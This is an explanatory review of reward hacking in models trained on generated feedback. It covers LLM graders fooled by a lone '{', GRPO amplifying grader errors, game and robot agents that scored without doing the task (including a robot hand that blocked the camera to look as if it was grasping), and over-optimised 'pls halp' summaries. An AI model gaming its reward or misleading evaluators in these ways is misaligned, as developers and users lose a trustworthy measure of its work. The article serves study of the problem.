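# Reward hacking in models trained on generated feedback or generated data

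## What a model is trained on when feedback or data is generated

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's score through outputs that lack the quality its designers wanted the score to measure. For example, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on maths problems with a second language model as the grader. The trained model began answering with a single "{", which the grader marked as correct.

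Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly take the training signal from other models, which score answers, vote on them or write examples to imitate. These signals only approximate what the developers want. Training a model to score highly therefore also leads it to outputs that the signal rates better than the developers would.

### The training loop

A policy is the model under training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. A reward is a number attached to an output. The training loop samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs likelier, then repeats with the adjusted policy. The reward that the loop increases is the proxy reward. Careful experimenters keep a more trusted measure, the gold reward, out of the loop and use it only for checking.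 A spurious output, such as "{", scores well on the proxy but lacks the quality the proxy stands for.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic form of this training in three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses and fit a scoring model to them, and then optimise the language model against that scoring model. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to predict each next word of a specific text. The preference method grades whole responses and indicates only which ones are better, so the model has much more freedom in how it produces a good response. Lambert warns that the reward is "at best a proxy objective".

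Developers can use a score in ways that optimize for it more or less strongly. The weakest is best-of-n selection, which does not change the model's weights. The model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Even this can surface rare outputs. A trick that appears in one of every hundred answers has an 8 percent chance of appearing at least once in 8 samples and a 47 percent chance in 64. Filtered fine-tuning is stronger because it trains the model to imitate the answers that passed the filter, so its next samples resemble them. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection at every step on fresh samples, and it can make low-scoring answers less likely as well as high-scoring ones more likely.

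*DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts the methods that change a model's parameters into one scheme. All of them make the model more or less likely to produce particular texts, but they differ in where the texts come from and how much weight each one gets. Fine-tuning on chosen examples weights them all equally. Filtering keeps only the answers that pass a check. Reinforcement learning makes the weight depend on the score. In an experiment with a small maths model, filtering samples from the current policy did about as well at first as filtering samples from the starting model, and clearly better later on. Sampling from the current policy is useful if the score is right, but if the score is wrong somewhere, it also means that a newly learned trick appears among the samples scored in the next round.

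Many experiments in this field use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the same paper introduced. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers (64 in that paper) and a grader scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. GRPO also discourages large changes to the policy in a single update and penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one training began with.

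If the grader accepts two of eight answers, GRPO gives each accepted answer a push of about +1.7 and each rejected one −0.6. If the grader accepts only one of the eight, that answer gets +2.6. The largest push therefore goes to the only accepted answer on a hard question, even if that answer is "{" and every honest attempt failed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, makes the same point more generally, that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

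### Where generated signals come from

A reward model is trained on comparisons between outputs to give any single output a numerical score. The comparisons may come from people or from another model. In either case, the score for an output unlike those in its training data is an extrapolation.

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs directly. Researchers call it a verifier when it only decides whether an answer is correct, usually by comparing the answer with a reference answer. When a judge grades an essay or medical advice, developers often give it a rubric, a list of criteria. Sometimes a model writes the rubric too.

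Pseudo-labels don't require a reference answer. The policy answers a question many times, the majority answer becomes the label, and training rewards answers that match it. Model-written examples don't require a score during training. One model writes solutions or conversations, and another learns to imitate them. The second model can inherit behaviors that earlier selection produced in the first.

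Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, observe that when a judge model replaces human raters, the policy is trained toward that model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. They also consider hand-written programs, such as unit tests and answer checkers, to be narrow proxies. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess.

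### Quality, bias and noise

It helps to split a score into parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the part of the error that depends on features of the output, such as length, flattery or self-praise, and recurs whenever they do. Noise is the part that doesn't repeat. By their definition, reward hacking is happening when the average bias in the policy's outputs is rising while the average true quality is flat or falling. The gold reward matters because nobody can see true quality, bias and noise separately in an ordinary training run.

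Biased and random grading errors have very different effects under selection, even when the error rate is the same. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers. Ten are empty strings and 990 are real attempts, of which 30 percent (297) are correct. One grader is perfect except that it always accepts the empty string, so it makes 10 mistakes. Another accepts wrong answers at random and makes 10 mistakes on average. Both graders accept about 1.4 percent of wrong answers, so they have the same false-positive rate.

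The biased grader passes every empty string and 30 percent of real attempts. If filtered fine-tuning makes each kind of output grow in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of empty strings to real attempts grows by a factor of about 3.3 each round.

| Rounds of training | Empty strings | Accepted by the biased grader | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
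| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% | 2% |

Under the random grader an empty string passes 1.4 percent of the time and an attempt about 31 percent. After one round, empty strings have dropped from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. The grader still makes mistakes, but no behaviour collects them reliably, so there is nothing for the policy to learn from them. (The sums hold the success rate of honest attempts at 30 percent. In a real run it would rise, which would slow the takeover by empty strings without reversing it, as long as attempts sometimes fail.)

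Random error in the feedback mostly weakens the training signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this error with two rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones. The fraction of the signal that survives is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, a quantity known as Youden's J. A grader that errs 20 percent of the time in each direction therefore leaves 60 percent of the signal. If J is negative, training moves the policy in the wrong direction. The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites an experiment in which a model reached 72 percent on a maths benchmark after the rewards on 40 percent of questions were randomly flipped, against 76 percent with clean rewards. In the same experiment, however, a model from another family collapsed at a 30 percent flip rate, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

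In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest evidence of how the effects of random and consistent errors differ. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly, and introduced errors into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but left the final result much the same. They then made the checker accept any output that contained a chosen word. Learning stalled early when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed when it was "python". Gupta and Joshi give the accuracies as 64.3 and 0.6 percent, respectively, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean checker.

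The gap between the two words arose because rewarding a word also reinforced the kind of answer that came with it. Answers with "Certainly!" contained the usual reasoning, most of it correct. Answers with "python" contained a short piece of code that the model could not run, followed by an invented result.

A grader's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how good the trained model would be. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers that were close to the right one. They then cut the tolerated range in half, leaving only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. The stricter checker had a lower error rate at the start but produced a worse model, presumably because it taught the model to err in one direction. Wrongful rejections did less harm. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to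 answer in Chinese, and the other filled its answers with repeated English words until the language detector failed. Both then kept improving at arithmetic.

A policy can also fail to exploit a consistent error. The table above assumes that empty strings appear in the samples; if the policy produces one only once in a million answers, it effectively never gets scored. In the arithmetic experiments, rare phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers became even rarer because the accurate part of the reward discouraged them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined errors that nobody had planted in the test suite for a common set of Python exercises, which consistently accepts some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points and left accuracy on held-out problems essentially unchanged, and that the number of wrongly accepted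 programs did not grow over 800 steps. A consistent error therefore makes reward hacking possible, but whether a policy exploits it depends on what the policy already tends to write.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a formal version. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

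$$J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_1(\pi') < J_1(\pi).$$

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic (true value 1) than to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed plan, but hackable if the robot can base its actions on a coin toss. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 in true reward. Cleaning only the attic, and only when the coin lands heads, earns one half on both on average. Switching from the kitchen plan to the coin plan therefore raises the proxy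 reward and halves the true reward.

In general, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are equivalent (they rank every policy in the same order) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value). The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case; the full statement is in its first corollary. The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum over what the policy does. If policies can vary slightly in every direction, two nontrivial rewards that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders must rank all policies the same way. The result still holds when only policies that already do well on the proxy are considered, since those can vary in every direction too.

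If the list of policies is finite, however, some proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent always passes the test. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this theorem needs a minor correction, an added condition that rules out a degenerate case where the policies' behaviours all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but this doesn't help a developer who has one particular reward model and cannot check it against every policy that training might reach.

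A learned reward model is almost certainly hackable in this sense, so nobody can declare it safe to optimise without limit. But hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", as Skalse and colleagues write. A reward counts as hackable if some change in behaviour would raise it while lowering the true reward, regardless of whether training would find that change or how much true reward would be lost. The definition therefore includes harmless cases. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would score badly on dishes but very well on the true reward, and that disagreement is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable. The theorem also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the resulting notion of a safe proxy "clearly too restrictive" and argues, rightly it seems, that a useful definition should first separate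 reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. The theorem is best taken as a reason to limit optimisation, for instance with a KL penalty, and to keep checking against something outside the training loop.

Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is an early, informal statement of the reward hacking problem. It applies to exam results and hospital waiting times as well as reward models, and it does not specify when the measure fails or by how much.

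### Errors that are something else

A labelling error in generated data leads to reward hacking when the policy shifts towards outputs that are wrongly marked as good, so that the proxy reward rises and the gold reward doesn't. An error may also harm the model without the policy ever learning to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy across five maths benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, by 1.5 points at 10 percent and 9.8 points at 100 percent. This loss came from training on wrong answers and didn't involve reward hacking.

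To tell whether a factual error came from reward hacking, one also has to look at what training rewarded, because the error alone doesn't show its cause. A model may give the wrong year for a battle because its original training text said little about the date or got it wrong, and no grader ever preferred the wrong year. It would be reward hacking if a judge had scored confident inventions above honest admissions of ignorance and the model had come to invent more during training.

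Models also degrade when developers repeatedly train them on their own unselected outputs, even though no score is involved. Each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous one's outputs, so rare outputs drop out by chance. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a model trained on that sample is unlikely to produce it again. Over many rounds the range of outputs narrows, whether or not the lost ones were any good. If a grader selects outputs between rounds, what survives depends on the grader's judgments, including its mistakes, rather than on chance alone.

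## Game and robot agents that scored without doing the task

Some of the clearest early cases of reward hacking come from video games and simulated robots. In these settings, researchers usually call the trained system an agent, and its policy produces actions such as turning a boat or moving a gripper. Anyone who watches a recording can see whether the agent did the task, so a high score earned some other way is easy to spot.

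### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand the goal as finishing quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect racing ability and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

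The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets on every lap, just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The agent earned genuine points and had no bug to exploit, but the assumption that scoring points goes along with racing was wrong. It presumably holds for people, who mostly try to finish the race and hit targets on the way.

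DeepMind (2020) explains the case as one of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because the final reward comes too rarely to learn from. Shaping can change which behaviour is best. It can't do so if the rewards are "potential-based". In the simplest version, which ignores any discount on later rewards, the designer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, for example the distance covered along the track, and pays the difference whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

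$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Under a potential-based bonus, a boat that circles gains potential on one side of the loop and loses it on the other, so a full lap earns no net bonus. The CoastRunners targets instead gave the boat points for three hits per lap, for as many laps as time allowed. A potential-based bonus would have removed the incentive to circle without designers having to foresee the loop in the lagoon. But it only preserves whatever behaviour the main reward favours, so designers still have to get the main reward right.

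OpenAI proposed other remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. It could learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is usually to finish. Or people could judge its behaviour, and a very small amount of feedback might have been enough here. OpenAI also warned in the same post that if a neural network computes the reward, it may give high values to behaviour that matches no reasonable goal. Learned reward models later had much the same problem.

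### A hand between the camera and the object

Six months later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They replaced the hand-written score with a reward predictor trained on human judgments, an early form of today's reward model. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one, and they continued to make new comparisons while the agent trained.

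If $s(A)$ is the total predicted reward over clip $A$, the model of human choice is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s(A)}}{e^{s(A)} + e^{s(B)}}.$$

Equal totals mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means an 88 percent chance that the person picks $A$. Fitting adjusts the predictor until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. (Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random 10 percent of the time, since people sometimes slip even when the difference is obvious.)

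The method worked well on many tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. On several tasks, training on human feedback worked better than training on the official score. In the driving game Enduro, for example, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which gave the agent something to learn from before it could pass one.

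OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that in the video it appeared to be grasping. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for evaluators to judge. OpenAI gave no figure for how often such behaviour occurred, so the case is evidence that it can arise but gives little indication of how common it is.

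In CoastRunners, the agent exploited a written rule, and anyone who read it could see that it rewarded hitting targets. The robot hand exploited the limits of what the evaluator could see. The evaluator would have known that the robot should grasp the object rather than hover in front of it, but the video didn't show the difference. The reward predictor may have been perfectly accurate about which clips people would prefer. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake, whereas a better view corrected it.

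The predictor can also fail when every comparison is labeled correctly. Christiano and colleagues tested a version in which all comparisons came from the beginning of training and the labels came from the game's real score, so there were no evaluator errors to exploit. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The early comparisons covered only an untrained agent's play, and the predictor captured only part of the reward. Fresh comparisons do help here, because they show the evaluator what the agent is doing now.

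Learned feedback can therefore go wrong in two ways. People may approve of behaviour they don't want, or the predictor may reward behaviour they don't approve of. The robot hand is an example of the first, which matters most for language models because text can mislead human raters in much the same way. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) develops a general theory of feedback from evaluators who see only part of what happens. It uses the term "deceptive inflation" for behaviour that earns a better evaluation by making the evaluator overestimate how well things went.

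### More capable agents, worse results

These cases are anecdotes, and they don't show whether a better agent would have done more or less of the intended task. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this question experimentally in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, where the policy drives a few cars among simulated human drivers; a COVID-19 outbreak, where it sets the lockdown level; Type 1 diabetes, where it doses a patient's insulin; and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, each wrong in a known way, and kept a true reward for measurement.

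Some of the proxies included the right factors but gave them the wrong weights, for instance by penalising lane changes too little. Others replaced the intended measure with a plausible substitute, such as average speed instead of commute time, or measured speed only near the point where two roads merge. One pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions.

They then varied the agent's capability. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on the same proxy and tracked both rewards during training. To change the resolution of the actions, they rounded the acceleration that the traffic policy chose to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, so a smaller step allowed finer control. They also varied the amount of noise in the agent's observations.

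More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it dropped abruptly at some level of capability, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The count doesn't estimate a rate for real systems, because the experimenters chose the errors themselves.

The merging task shows how an abrupt change can come about. Smaller networks let the controlled car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it. An example with made-up speeds shows how stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten slow to 20 metres per second, so the average is 20. If it stays put, the nine drive at 24 and the tenth at 0, so the average is 21.6, which is 8 percent higher even though the tenth car never merges.

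Now suppose that a clumsy policy, by stopping in the wrong place, gets an average of only 19 out of the blocking strategy. Merging is still better, and training settles on it. With slightly finer control blocking yields 20.1, and the best policy changes from one strategy to the other. The proxy rises by half a percent at the changeover while the true reward collapses. On this account nobody could have predicted the collapse by extending the curve from weaker agents, and the proxy curve would show nothing unusual when it came. (Training doesn't always find the best policy, so the switch may come later than this arithmetic suggests, or not at all.)

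*Correlated Proxies* illustrates how large the losses can be. It reuses three of these environments, with different rewards in the diabetes case, and adds a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. This is similar to the hand in front of the camera. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The base policy is a sensible starting behaviour; in the traffic environment, it is based on a standard model of human driving.

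| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all four cases, the agent did worse after training on the proxy than it would have with no training. In traffic, where the true reward is the negative of total commute time, total commute time was about 25 times as long as under the base policy. Yet each proxy was positively correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy usually met. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation between speed and short commutes among ordinary drivers gave no information about what happens when a car does.

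### Detecting the change, or preventing it

Because the proxy reward does not reveal hacking, Pan and colleagues proposed an anomaly-detection task. A detector is given a trusted policy, known to behave acceptably, and must classify an unknown policy as hacking its reward or not. Their baseline detectors measured how much the two policies' actions differed. Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hacking policy above a random acceptable one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No detector was reliable on all the tasks, since each scored below 0.6 on at least one.

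The blood glucose case in *Correlated Proxies* suggests one reason. At any moment, the hacking policy is only a little more likely than the base policy to give slightly less insulin. These differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The two policies therefore look similar when compared by single actions but very different when compared by the states they reach.

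The same distinction matters for prevention. The usual KL penalty compares actions. *Correlated Proxies* instead penalises differences in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy is in each state and takes each action there. Write $\Delta J_1$ and $\Delta J_2$ for the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If the two rewards have correlation $r$ there, then

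$$\Delta J_1 \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta J_2 - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. The bound requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy has zero chance of doing. With a correlation of 0.5, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees some true gain only while $\chi^2$ is below about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.9 the limit is about 5.3.

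In the glucose environment, the KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4 thousand, no better than the base policy. The occupancy penalty gave −47.6 thousand, close to what training on the true reward achieved. Both results use the best penalty strength, but Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that it can't be chosen by the true reward when that reward is unknown. They also found that policies trained with the occupancy penalty still entered states the base policy never visits, because the network that estimates the difference in occupancy was undertrained.

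Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. This improved worst-case returns and kept the true reward competitive, but a developer still has to guess the correlation.

### What carries over to language models

The direction of the effect probably carries over to other tasks. A proxy that agrees with the goal on ordinary behaviour can stop agreeing once training changes the policy's behaviour, and that argument isn't specific to cars or insulin. *Correlated Proxies* found the same pattern in a chat model trained on a small reward model. The score from a larger reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

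The thresholds are much harder to transfer to language models. The simulated policies choose from narrow sets of actions, such as an acceleration or a lockdown level, and rounding an acceleration has no obvious counterpart in text. A language model picks from tens of thousands of word pieces at every step, so it has far more ways to go wrong. It has also already been trained extensively on human writing, which makes some tricks very unlikely at first and others quite familiar.

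Penalties on actions are less of a worry in ordinary chat than in the glucose simulator, because comparing actions and comparing occupancy are equivalent when the episode ends after one reply. The two comparisons differ when a model works through many turns or uses tools.

The biggest difference between these environments and text is that their true reward can be measured, while text has no equivalent quantity. A traffic simulator can add up commute times exactly, and Pan and colleagues knew the true reward because they had written it. *Correlated Proxies* trained a policy directly on the true reward in every environment except chat, where the larger reward model that stood in for the true reward could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

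## Summaries trained against a learned reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They had no exact measure of a summary's quality to train on, so they relied on human judgements. Paid labellers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The public dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

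### From comparisons to a score

The reward model started as a copy of a summariser that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues added an output layer that gives a single number $r(x, y)$ for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. If the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

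$\sigma$ gives the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice, as it did for Christiano and colleagues' video clips. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred summary scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so confident mistakes dominate the training.

The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did well on ordinary tests. On pairs of summaries from an untuned summariser of the same size, it agreed with labellers 70 percent of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (71 percent). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher in 97 percent of cases.

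The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even though the posts in that test came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this error, but in 42 percent of cases it scored a post's title higher when the title appeared twice. Both models also tended to score longer summaries higher.

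To train the policy, Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method from which GRPO descends. The reward for a summary was

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the summariser before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the second term equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of summary on which the reward model was trained.

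With a sensible $\beta$, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation.

### Summaries that were optimised too hard

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

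Summaries from the most heavily optimised policy followed a template. For a post from a tenant whose fridge had been broken for a month, the policy wrote that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", which was "negatively effecting lease both financially and relationally thoght wise". After some swearing, the summary ended with "pls halp". Another summary used "stubbornly postponees" for a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, and summaries about an employee, a roommate and a girlfriend followed much the same pattern. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The closing plea may come from the same weakness as the bonus for "What should I do?", since the policy was trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model.

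The learned reward was still a better proxy for quality than ROUGE, a standard metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When the researchers ran a similar test selecting summaries by ROUGE, quality stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level.

### A large reward model in place of people

Human labels are too expensive for tracing the whole rise and fall under many conditions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as the truth by definition. The term "gold reward" in this field owes much to their setup, which had four steps:

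1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to general instructions of many kinds, not just requests for summaries.
2. The gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, without any random error. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which 10 percent were held back for testing.
3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from the labels.
4. A policy of 1.2 billion parameters was optimised against a proxy, either by best-of-n selection or by PPO, and the gold model scored the outcome.

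Because the labels contain no mistakes, any gap between the proxy and gold reward models comes from what the proxy failed to learn. The design doesn't cover the other way feedback fails, in which evaluators approve of something they don't want, as with the robot hand in front of the camera.

One prompt in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado and its swirling winds, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a confused description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

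### The shape of the curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. With the initial policy's average score set to zero, two formulas fitted:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ determines how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it.

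Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

(One caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

The best-of-n curve returns to zero when $d$ is twice its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to $d = 0$, where it implies an infinite slope.

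For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from $n$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$. Barring ties, the divergence between the two is

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

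For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats (natural-log units), so $d = 2.43$. With invented constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95. With these constants, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to about 147 samples.

| Samples | KL (nats) | d | Gold score if a = 1, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
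| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples. The formula still held when they extended the experiment to 60,000, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing points. The evidence for the exact reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. The formula fitted well there too, but a plain quadratic in $d$ had a similar error.

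KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy for the same gain. The policy that produced "pls halp" had moved about 250 nats, and best-of-n would need around $10^{109}$ samples to move that far. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

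### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with proxy score $s$, the average gold score is then

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. Selecting on the proxy is less efficient as a result, but the gold score keeps rising as long as the proxy score does.

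A fall requires errors that depend on the output, which is bias in the earlier decomposition. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within the range of lengths in that data, and the proxy extends the pattern to lengths where it no longer holds. They interpret $b$ as a measure of such failures and relate $a$ to ordinary noise. The experiments don't separately test this interpretation of the fitted constants.

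### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, $a$ barely changed with the proxy's size, while $b$ fell steadily, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The peak lies at $e^{a/b-1}$, so even a small reduction in $b$ moves it substantially. If $a/b$ is 2.5 and $b$ drops by a tenth, the peak is 32 percent further out and 19 percent higher.

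More labels also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Adding new labels worked better than repeating old ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one. Surprisingly, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. In the simulated environments of Pan and colleagues, more capable agents had often exploited the proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, so their result is weak evidence that language models behave differently from those agents.

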